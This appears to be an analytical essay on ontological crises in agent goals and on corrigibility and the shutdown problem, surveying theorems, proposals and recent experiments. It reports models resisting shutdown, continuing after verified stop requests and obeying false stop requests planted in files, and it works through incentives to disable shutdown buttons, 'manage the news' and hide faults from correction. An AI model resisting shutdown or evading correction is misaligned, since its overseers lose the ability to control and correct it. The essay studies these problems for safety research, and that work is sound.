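Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, begins with a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its utility function takes as inputs the objects in its model of the world, which are coins, furniture, people and pets. When a prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics, the utility function receives a list of particles instead of coins and returns an error, and the robot crashes. People have faced this problem too, though mostly in a mild form.

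Dai argues that human values have the same structure as the robot's. In their everyday model of the world, people distinguish themselves, other people and mere matter, and they treat a person's pain as a label attached to that person, but physics contains no such labels. A human can be selfish just by treating the object marked "self" differently, while an AI that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of itself.

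People's values don't break down when they learn physics, because they keep their old model of the world, along with its values, and use physics only for particular predictions. Dai considers this clever, but doubts that it will still work if people run as many copies on different kinds of hardware, or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries. Dai also takes seriously the possibility that human values have no satisfactory translation into the terms of a better model. Many people want their morality not to be arbitrary, so they would want a principled translation, but evolution may have assembled their concepts too haphazardly for one to exist.

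One commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few, since many translations would agree with how people behave now. Both views could be right, because someone could have many translations available and still reject each one as arbitrary.

Another commenter proposed that no translation is necessary. One process in the brain turns the world into a mental picture, and another turns the picture into a judgement of value, so together they already take the physical world as input and give a value as output. This works for familiar cases, but the joined process includes the brain's mistakes, so it would assign the same value to a convincing hologram of a happy friend as to a real happy friend. Separating the mistakes from the values takes a further judgement about what the picture was supposed to represent.

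### Terms that split

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, philosophers as different as Plato and Lucretius assumed that identity gives people their reason to care about their own futures, and disagreed only about what identity consists in. Copying would make that assumption harder to defend.

Suppose a man cares only about his own future wealth. He is about to enter a machine that will make an exact duplicate of him in another city and leave his original body as it was. Before he enters, he can choose either for the duplicate to receive $1,000 and the man in the original body nothing, or for each to receive $400.

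- If "my future self" means whoever has the original body, the first offer is worth $0 to him and the second $400.
- If it means everyone who will remember being him, added together, the first offer is worth $1,000 and the second $800.

The two definitions agreed in every situation he had faced before, so he cannot work out which one he meant from his past choices or from any further facts about the machine. He can plan as well as ever, but he has to choose what to plan for, and another man with the same history could choose differently.

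Splitting can bring different goals closer together or drive similar goals apart. Ngo compares an egoist, who cares only about his own pleasure, with a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. If both come to believe Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree, little changes for the utilitarian, but the egoist may start to care about people who are partly him, which moves him towards the utilitarian. In another of Ngo's examples, two people who refuse to coerce others come to think of themselves as made up of many competing parts. One decides that forcing oneself to do something is also coercion and the other doesn't, so they end up living quite differently.

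Category boundaries raise the same difficulty. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* compares the moral status of chimpanzees with a diamond-loving agent's first encounter with carbon-14. Once people see that minds consist of parts, they can ask whether an animal with only some of those parts deserves the concern they give to persons. Even if they knew everything about a chimpanzee's brain, they would still have to decide whether it deserves that concern.

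Some recent work asks the question about AI systems, which are already routinely copied. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, argues that AIs have no need to think of themselves as single, isolated instances that age and die, but may do so because people train them to resemble humans. An AI that wanted to survive could want one conversation to continue, its stored parameters to remain intact, or later models to share its character. These would be very different goals, and ending a conversation would frustrate only the first. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks a parallel question about humanity's survival, namely why the "us" whose future is at stake could not include superintelligent machines. An AI instructed to preserve "us" might need to know whether the word includes them.

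### Terms that refer to nothing

In standard decision theory, an agent can keep a goal about phlogiston after it learns chemistry. Suppose an agent wants only as much phlogiston as possible and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that phlogiston exists. It estimates that if phlogiston exists, building laboratories would yield 500 units and buying charcoal would yield 80. If phlogiston does not exist, every plan yields nothing. The expected yields are 0.0005 units for the laboratories, 0.00008 for the charcoal and 0 for idleness, so the agent builds laboratories. It would make the same choices if it were certain that phlogiston existed, because the small probability reduces every plan's expected yield by the same factor.

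More evidence against phlogiston doesn't change what the agent does unless it also changes which of the remaining phlogiston theories is most plausible. Even if the probability that phlogiston exists falls to one in a billion, the agent still builds laboratories, because it has nothing to gain or lose in any world without phlogiston. Its beliefs are accurate, and it would bet heavily against phlogiston if the winnings helped it make more phlogiston in the worlds that matter to it.

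*Ontology identification problem* describes a similar agent in more detail. The agent has unlimited computing power and wants diamonds, which it counts as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its designers knew about atoms but not nuclei, and built it to consider only universes in which atoms are indivisible. When it observes the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. It then tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital adds that an agent that fully accepted quantum physics but valued all universes without indivisible carbon equally would behave the same way.

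These examples support Yudkowsky's claim that a phlogiston maximiser is possible if a paperclip maximiser is. The phlogiston maximiser can be highly intelligent, and its goal gives it no reason to change. But it is easier to exploit. Suppose its best plan would succeed in 1% of the worlds where phlogiston exists, so that its overall chance of success is one in a hundred million. If a stranger claims to have a jar containing as much phlogiston as the plan would produce, and the agent thinks there is one chance in ten million that this is true, it should hand over everything it owns for the jar. A paperclip maximiser would rarely face such a choice, because it has reliable ways of making paperclips.

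An empty goal also loses almost all its influence once the agent has another goal. If the agent valued paperclips as much as units of phlogiston, and could make 300 paperclips with the resources for the laboratories, it would compare 300 paperclips with an expected 0.0005 units of phlogiston. It would choose phlogiston only if the possible yield were more than 600,000 times larger. Most people who stop believing in something they valued don't go on acting for the slim chance that it exists, perhaps because they have other things to care about.

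The goal does lapse if the agent gives phlogiston a probability of exactly zero, since every plan then has the same value. Few empirical claims should be given zero probability, but a contradiction should. An agent that wanted to meet a married bachelor would know that no plan could succeed once it saw the contradiction. Armstrong's example of wanting to disprove *modus ponens* falls in between, because an agent may not have ruled the task out completely.

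Someone who loses their religious belief may find that their goals depend on something that doesn't exist. Suppose a woman thinks that whatever God wants is good, and then stops believing in God. Yudkowsky describes three consistent responses. She could mourn the loss and value nothing in its place. She could look for the nearest thing to a god and obey that instead. Or she could return to the feelings that made the theory attractive, such as compassion or awe, and use them to decide what to value in a world without God. He expects the last to appeal to most people. Similarly, he says that someone who came to value "caloric", the fluid that scientists once thought heat was, would do better to return to liking warmth than to look for another fluid.

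The woman could return to the feelings she had before her theory, but a machine whose programmers wrote "maximise phlogiston" into it may have nothing to return to. Even people who can return this way might lose something by it. Yudkowsky points out that Christian theology helped to produce the movement against slavery, so discarding every conviction that grew out of a factual mistake might discard some of the best ones.

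Dai doubts that losing one's faith is much of an ontological crisis, although LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis* gives it as a clear example. Someone who stops believing in God still believes in themselves, other people and matter. A commenter on Ngo's *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* made the related point that a child who finds that nobody baked the promised cake has not changed his values. Another replied that God is different because, for many believers, God is what makes other things good. A believer of this kind who lost faith would have to reconsider everything, while the child would value biscuits as much as before.

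### Sense data and pointers

One way designers could try to avoid translating the goal is to define it by the agent's sense data, because the possible sequences of sensor readings stay the same whatever theory explains them. AIXI avoids ontological crises this way. De Blanc rejects the approach because people who build agents care about changes in the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

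*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) reviews an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which such agents may have access to a "delusion box" that lets them rewrite their own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most *r*P + (1 − P). With *r* = 0.6, the agent prefers the box once P is above about 0.71, and it can raise P by exploring. Ring and Orseau conclude that agents that seek reward, and some other kinds, would choose to delude themselves. A goal stated in terms of sense data still makes sense under any new theory, but it no longer has much to do with what its designers wanted.

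Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model. The designer describes what to look for, perhaps with text and pictures, and the agent matches the description to structures in its model. Such an agent has no more reason to use the delusion box than an agent that wants paperclips has to alter its paperclip counter. The approach replaces the problem of self-delusion with a problem of ontology, because the description may match nothing in the model, and then the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard expects it to work in the physical world, because designers already know a good deal about that world, but not in an arbitrary environment.

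The other way is to give the agent a goal that points to whatever turns out to be right. A commenter on *Ontology identification problem* argued that indirect goals escape the difficulty, because an agent that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This seems correct for ordinary changes, since people did not lose track of their friends when physicists discovered quarks. The worry on Arbital is about an agent whose designers wrote the definition by hand, for example as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, and which then discovers that the world contains only quantum fields.

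A goal that points to what is right has a further weakness, because the same three things can happen to the concept "right". It may be refined by moral philosophy, split into several moralities with an equal claim to the word, or turn out to refer to nothing. An agent that thought there was a 10% chance that objective moral facts exist, and cared only about them, would act as if they existed, just as the phlogiston maximiser does with phlogiston. People might not like the result, especially if the agent's best guess about those facts were strange.

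Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition requires no such facts, because it points to people's own informed wishes. But he concedes that there are several consistent ways to work out what those wishes are. One could preserve people's explicit moral theories wherever possible, keep only those that came from reliable reasoning, or start again from their basic intuitions. He does not know which would give an acceptable answer, and suggests that someone may have to look at the results before choosing. The best use of a pointer is probably to let people put off the choice until they know more, though somebody still has to make it.

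### Whether paperclips survive better than human values

Of the goals discussed so far, maximising paperclips looks like one of the safest from this problem. A paperclip is a piece of bent wire that holds paper, and no discovery about the wire's smallest parts would show that paperclips never existed. *Ontology identification problem* notes that a realistic agent would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. New physics could replace the lowest level of the model without removing paperclips from the higher ones.

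Taylor doubts that "paperclip" would remain a natural category and thinks the concept matters most at about the human level. She is probably right that a superintelligence would rarely need the concept except to pursue a goal about paperclips, but an agent can keep using a concept for that purpose alone. The harder question is which objects count as paperclips. An agent that makes as many paperclips as possible has a reason to make them tiny, so it must decide whether a hook made of a few hundred atoms, too small to hold any paper, is still a paperclip. New knowledge is likely to change what the agent makes, perhaps beyond recognition, but not to make it stop.

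Human values depend on many more concepts, some of which seem more fragile. Ngo argues that human values began as rough rules for satisfying innate drives, and that such rules tend to use messy concepts. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may struggle to keep that view after learning that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Ngo worries that few human values will fit naturally into much more sophisticated ontologies. Any mind that predicts the physical world probably has some use for a concept like "tree", but a mind very different from a human one may have little use for "happiness".

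The betting example is not very convincing. As a commenter observed, buying groceries and playing roulette remain different even if both are technically bets, and a person can still disapprove of roulette. Another commenter wrote that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is a real part of useful models of human beings. An AI that dropped the concept would disregard people's wishes about how others should understand them. Language models also learn such concepts from human writing, so they do not have to reinvent them from physics.

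An agent that values many things is partly protected from losing them all. Suppose a person values 50 separate things, and each has an independent 2% chance of turning out to refer to nothing. There is a 36% chance that all 50 survive, but on average 49 do. An agent with a single goal has a 98% chance of keeping it and a 2% chance of losing everything. The protection fails if the values depend on one another. If nothing matters without conscious experience, and a better theory included no such thing, the person would lose all the other values too. A commenter on Ngo's essay imagined a robot that valued only pleasure and learned that no being in its universe could feel anything, which would leave it with nothing to value.

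William Gillis (2016) doubts that any fixed goal could survive serious science. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, he argues that people get through ontological crises because they are not unified agents. Their different moods and inner voices each try out the new picture of the world, some more successfully than others, and then merge again into a slightly different person. If this is the only way through, any AI capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values, and a strict paperclip maximiser would never learn enough to be dangerous.

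The argument depends on that "if", and the evidence for it comes from a single species. A paperclip maximiser could use the new physics to predict events and its old concept of a paperclip to evaluate them, much as Dai describes people doing. Gillis is more persuasive about agents whose concepts and motives are closely mixed, as in humans and perhaps in trained neural networks. Armstrong makes a similar point on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, in the episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He describes growth in an AI's capabilities as partly a change in its model of the world, and expects things to go "hideously wrong" if its goals keep their original, naive definitions while the model changes. The danger in such a system is that the AI's understanding improves while its goal still refers to something that only resembled what its designers wanted.

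## Goals of accepting shutdown and correction

Unlike most of the goals examined so far, corrigibility is the first goal that many people who worry about advanced AI would want to give it. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, sets out the idea, and the philosopher David Thorstad lists its four requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

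Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong names corrigibility as an exception to the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, but a corrigible agent only has to care about its own operation and what its programmers may do to it. The goal also passes Arbital's payment test, because if aliens paid people to stop work whenever a supervisor asked, most people could earn the money. Unlike the wish to be stupid, this goal doesn't damage the agent's ability to plan while it is running. A highly intelligent agent that wants only to stop when asked therefore seems possible.

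Such an agent would be useless, though, and the difficulty begins when it must also get something done. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, describes the task as giving an AI one goal to pursue until someone presses its shutdown button and a different goal afterward. Either goal alone may be easy to combine with intelligence, but an agent pursuing the first usually has a reason to prevent the switch to the second.

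### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose an agent's goal makes continuing worth 100 and shutting down worth 0. There is an even chance that somebody will press its shutdown button, and disabling the button reduces the total by 1. Leaving the button alone gives the agent an expected value of 50, while disabling it guarantees 99, so the agent disables it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the calculation is the same if the agent's goal is to make paperclips.

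In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", which is reasoning that chooses actions for their outcomes. He reports that his institute tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. He adds that many lines of reasoning against accepting correction may first appear only at high levels of intelligence. If he is right, corrigibility could look secure in every system people can test safely.

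Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, states the incentive more generally. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human intervention, it expects to achieve that goal less fully if humans might override it. This applies even to many benevolent goals. But Clark concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

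*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a similarly qualified conclusion from a model of agents with randomly generated goals. Power, which includes staying in operation, is useful for most of these goals. However, ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals, so the result often predicts little. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

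An agent may also care about more than one thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent could similarly have an aversion to disabling its shutdown button that outweighs the benefit of doing so.

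The more the agent could achieve, the larger the aversion must be. In the example, it has to be worth more than 49 to stop the agent from disabling the button. If the agent becomes able to achieve 1,000 by continuing, the aversion has to be worth more than 499. A fixed aversion therefore becomes too small as the agent becomes more capable, much as a fixed preference for ignorance does. An aversion that grew with what the agent could achieve, or that took priority over every other goal, would avoid this problem.

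### An agent indifferent to its button

Soares and colleagues looked for an agent that would have no reason to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button. They used a method of Armstrong's that adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function. If somebody presses the button, this term makes up for whatever utility the agent loses by shutting down.

Let N(a) be the value the agent expects from action a if nobody presses the button, S(a) the value it expects if somebody does, and p the probability of a press. The compensation is N(a) − S(a), and the agent receives it only after a press. The expected value of action a is then

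p × [S(a) + N(a) − S(a)] + (1 − p) × N(a) = N(a).

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 100, because the agent gets 100 either from continuing or as compensation. Disabling the button is still worth 99, so the agent leaves it alone.

This agent acts as if nobody will press the button, even if it knows the true chance that somebody will. It refuses a bet that costs 1 and pays 1,000 if the button is pressed, because any winnings would reduce its compensation by the same amount.

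The agent's indifference also gives it no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the button will stop working unless the agent gives up 1 unit of utility to maintain it. Maintaining the button yields 99 units and neglecting it yields 100, so the agent lets it fail. If the agent builds helper machines, it has no reason to use resources to make them respond to the button. It therefore fails the requirements to repair safety measures and preserve the programmers' control. Soares and colleagues regarded the problem as unsolved.

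Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that such agents will make long-term investments even if they are very likely to be shut down before these pay off. For example, an agent might choose a project worth 100 next year over one worth 10 this week, despite a 99% chance of being shut down before the longer project pays off. The agent's owners could expect only 1 from the longer project.

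### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley earlier asked how many kinds of agent face this problem. In *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), he proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button.

One theorem connects an agent's preferences with its behaviour. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button if the agent does nothing, and the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. An agent that prefers the outcomes in which nobody presses the button will reliably lower the chance, and an agent that prefers the opposite will reliably raise it. The theorem has six conditions, most of which are hard for a useful agent to violate. For instance, the agent must think at least one step ahead and must want higher chances of whatever it prefers. The easiest condition to dispute is that the agent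 doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself.

Another theorem shows how rarely an agent will have no preference about shutdown. A run is one possible course of the agent's operation, up to its shutdown. Suppose an agent that discovers facts can have a short run or a long one, and can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose also that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and complete (given any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent).

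If this agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and it has a preference about the rest. In his later paper, Thornley compares exact indifference to a "knife edge" that an agent's preferences will rarely land on.

The remaining theorem covers agents that must give something up to influence the button. Suppose an agent is patient enough to give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down tonight or runs through tomorrow without discovering anything. It will then give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown tonight, if this lets it discover 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, but agents without patience are not much use for long projects.

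The theorems imply that an agent can be trusted to leave its button alone only if it violates at least one of their conditions, but they don't prove that corrigible agents are impossible. Armstrong's correcting term, for example, violates the condition that an agent's preference between two options should not depend on what else is available.

Training an agent to dislike tampering would violate a different condition, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that learns not to block a particular button may not have learned a general aversion to tampering. Even a general aversion might be too weak to stop the agent from tampering for an opportunity much better than any it met in training.

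### Agents that don't compare runs of different lengths

Thornley himself proposes violating completeness. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. These preferences are incomplete because improving one option doesn't create a preference between it and the other. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he calls POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). Such an agent would prefer a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but no number of facts would make it prefer a long run to a short one.

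Thornley treats a lack of preference as a disposition to choose at random. He argues that this would not make the agent resist shutdown half the time, because real choices are seldom between definite run lengths. Whatever a competent agent does, it should assign some probability to an early shutdown and some to a late one. Since it has no preference between the lengths, it should refuse to give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as a person who likes two flavours equally would not bribe the ice cream seller to rig a draw between them.

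In one example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can either allow a shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

| | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length, finds that allowing shutdown is better in both cases, and allows it. Like the agent with the correcting term, it can have accurate beliefs about shutdown. But Thornley's agent acts as if it could not change the chances of shutdown, whereas the agent with the correcting term acts as if shutdown will not happen. Designers can therefore make Thornley's agent take account of the risk that a long project will never finish.

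Thornley also shows that, with some further conditions, the agent will add up each option's value across run lengths without weighting the lengths by their probability. This lets it invest. Suppose it can earn a user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is worth 1 in a short run and 1 in a long one, totaling 2. The second is worth 0 and 3, totaling 3, so the agent invests.

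The same rule can make the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1 or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that its owners shut it down early is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. On average, working brings in $100 and stealing $3. But whether or not the agent is shut down early, stealing brings in $1 more than working, so it steals. Thornley replies that its owners can shut it down and retrain it to care about the law, which they could not do if it resisted.

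The agent might also resist shutdown in some cases. If it resists and survives, it may take this as evidence that it is powerful, which would make a late shutdown after resisting look especially good. Thornley argues that surviving with very little effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort. In his example, that effort raises its chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%.

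A more awkward case is what Soares and colleagues called managing the news. Suppose an agent earns $2 and then learns whether its prospects are good or bad, with equal chances. If they are bad, it keeps running but earns nothing more. If they are good, it would earn another $3 by continuing to run, but there is an 80% chance that its owners will shut it down first. Before hearing the news, it can build a robot that cuts this chance to 20%. The robot makes good prospects more common among the long runs, which raises their average from $2.50 to $3.33. Short runs are still worth $2, so an agent that judges long and short runs separately would build the robot if it were free.

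The agent would refuse to build the robot for $1, or for any price above about 42 cents. Thornley expects owners to be able to keep such arrangements costly, and expects agents to choose the cheapest method, which will often be easy to notice. These expectations are reasonable for ordinary machines, but less so for a superintelligence that finds very cheap ways to commit itself in advance.

### Experiments and objections

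The latest experiments appear in *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a report on LessWrong. The researchers placed agents in the same situation 32 consecutive times and reduced the reward each time an agent repeated a run length. Agents trained this way learn to choose the length at random and then do as well as they can within it. In small grid worlds, agents trained this way by two different methods were 11% and 18% better than agents with ordinary rewards at collecting coins in new grids, given their chosen run length.

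The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 questions that offered a good and a bad option for each of two run lengths. On new questions, Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always avoided the bad options.

A further test checked whether the models would accept a lower score for each run length in order to influence their shutdown. As in the paperclip table, this trade always raised the expected score. Unlike the training questions, the test's 500 questions had options with uncertain results. After training, Qwen's average probability of making the trade fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. The trade was Qwen's most likely choice on 59% of the questions before training and 0.6% afterwards. For Llama, the figure fell from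 53% to zero.

This is evidence that the training carries over to a new kind of choice, as Thornley's argument predicts. But the models still put substantial probability on giving something up to influence shutdown, and Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better for every run length. The evaluation was multiple choice, with no real stakes for the models, and it didn't test whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the disposition.

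Thornley argues that such an agent would have no need to change its preferences, because it can avoid money pumps by making a plan and keeping to it. But his agents violate another standard axiom, which might give them some reason to do so. He expects such changes to be resource-intensive, easy to notice and fairly harmless.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before its scheduled shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 1,000. An agent that chooses run lengths at random collects about 500 on average, and the loss has no upper limit. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

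The comparison fairly describes how the agent reasons, but unlike the tax-dodger, who would rather stay out of jail, the agent has no preference for a longer run. Owners who want the 1,000 coins can also postpone the shutdown themselves. The loss is more serious when only the agent knows that more time would be valuable. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this kind of loss.

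### Deferring to people who know better

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorems leave out the effect of asking the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running until a person objects. The objection is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also not want to defy the request.

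Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game, in which a robot wants whatever its owner wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 100 or −80 to its owner. Going ahead is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner will switch it off only if the plan is bad, the expected value is 50. The robot therefore wants the off switch to work, and would give up as much as 40 in value to keep it working.

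This reason for deferring weakens as the robot learns. Suppose it becomes 99% sure that the plan is good. Going ahead is now worth 98.2. Waiting for a perfect owner is worth 99, but waiting for an owner who makes the wrong decision 2% of the time is worth only about 97, so the robot goes ahead. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it can from people about what they want, it learns nothing more from their objections. If the agent has learned correctly, ignoring a mistaken objection does no harm by its owner's standards. But if its designers gave it the wrong method of learning what people want, it may become just as confident and stop listening when people most need it to listen.

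*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the person and the AI each know things the other does not. Giving either of them more information can make the AI wait for the person more or less often, even under ideal assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a game in which the AI tries to satisfy human preferences. It requires preferences about tasks to be independent of preferences about whether the AI is on or off.

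Thorstad and Thornley are partly concerned with different agents. A paperclip maximiser learns nothing about how to make more paperclips from a request to stop, so it has no reason to respond as Thorstad's dog does. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects machines to ignore urgent warnings of catastrophe has to argue that they will care so little about people, and that the difficulty of aligning them perfectly is not enough to show this. Thornley offers his proposal as a safeguard in case machines do care that little, and it could be worth having even if that is unlikely.

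### Whether corrigibility reinforces itself

Christiano takes nearly the opposite view to Yudkowsky. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent, even an imperfect one, will tend to become more corrigible. An agent that wants to do what its overseers would prefer will notice that they want to understand and correct it, so it will help them find its faults and try to build successors that do the same.

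Max Harms goes further in *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024) and proposes making corrigibility an agent's only final goal. The agent would do useful work because people asked it to, and would have no other goal to protect from them. It would refuse to make itself less corrigible for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. The goal would still be unusual, because the agent would have to preserve it when changing itself but let its overseers replace it, since an agent that resisted them would no longer be corrigible.

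Much depends on whether correction removes small faults. Suppose a new agent has 100 faults, and its overseers fix half of the ones they know about in each round of correction. If the agent reports all of them, about 0.1 are left on average after ten rounds. But if 5 of them are stray goals that give the agent a reason to hide them, those 5 remain after any number of rounds, even though the agent looks almost perfect to its overseers. Christiano's argument works if the agent's wish to be corrected extends to such goals. Yudkowsky worries that a goal about outcomes would override that wish.

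Corrigibility may also be hard to instil accurately. Thornley points out that avoiding shutdown by manipulating a user counts as resisting, while avoiding it by satisfying the user does not, and that the difference depends on complex human preferences. He therefore aims for a simpler condition, but it doesn't require the agent to repair its shutdown button or to build successors that accept shutdown. He argues that exact copies of the agent would share its preferences, and that training a different kind of successor would be hard to do and easy to notice.

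Rubi Hudson has suggested another way to separate the two demands. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, Hudson's method trains an agent to plan as if it could freely reject a shutdown request, but to accept the request when it comes. An agent that plans this way has no reason to prevent the request.

Corrigibility is therefore not an impossible goal for an intelligent agent. The agent with the correcting term and Thornley's agent both accept shutdown in most circumstances, and both follow decision rules that can be written down. Corrigibility may not last in an agent that defers only because it is uncertain, or in one whose aversion to tampering stays fixed while its opportunities grow. Thorstad objects that Thornley's agent is inefficient. Yudkowsky is best understood as claiming that the processes people use to build capable agents are unlikely to produce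 full corrigibility, and neither the theorems nor his institute's failure to find a formula proves that.

### What trained models do

Current systems sometimes resist shutdown, though the cause is disputed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of attempts. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. This suggests that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, not from a wish to keep running.

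*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven newer models more broadly by inserting requests to stop into recordings of software work. It ran 63,000 tests, covering 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

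The rates varied widely between models. On the set with the most failures, Qwen 3.8 27B did not comply in 11.7% of tests, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol and none for Claude Fable 5. Some models carried on even after confirming the signature. Common stated reasons were that the task came first or was nearly finished, though these may not be the real reasons.

Compliance depended heavily on whether the models could check who was asking. Without signatures, Fable 5's failure rate on the same set rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid false requests to stop in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, obeyed 26 of 32 false ones, while Qwen obeyed none. Stopping whenever anyone asks is therefore not the same as corrigibility, which requires recognising the right people.

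These tests can't show how the same models would behave in very different situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a pessimistic result, assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. For an agent that values the distant future enough, each goal that favours shutdown in a new situation has at least one counterpart, and possibly many, that favours staying on. Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work like this. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not usually steal an albino one, and an AI can likewise apply what it has learned about shutdown requests to a new case.

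Evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes Claude's character only in narrow contexts. Neither finding shows what stronger agents would do. The argument against corrigibility concerns agents that can work out how correction threatens their goals and can act to avoid it, and a model that behaves well may never have reasoned that far. Better evidence would come from tests of whether a model's willingness to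 accept correction lasts as models become more capable, have more to gain from avoiding correction, and reason for longer about their own goals.
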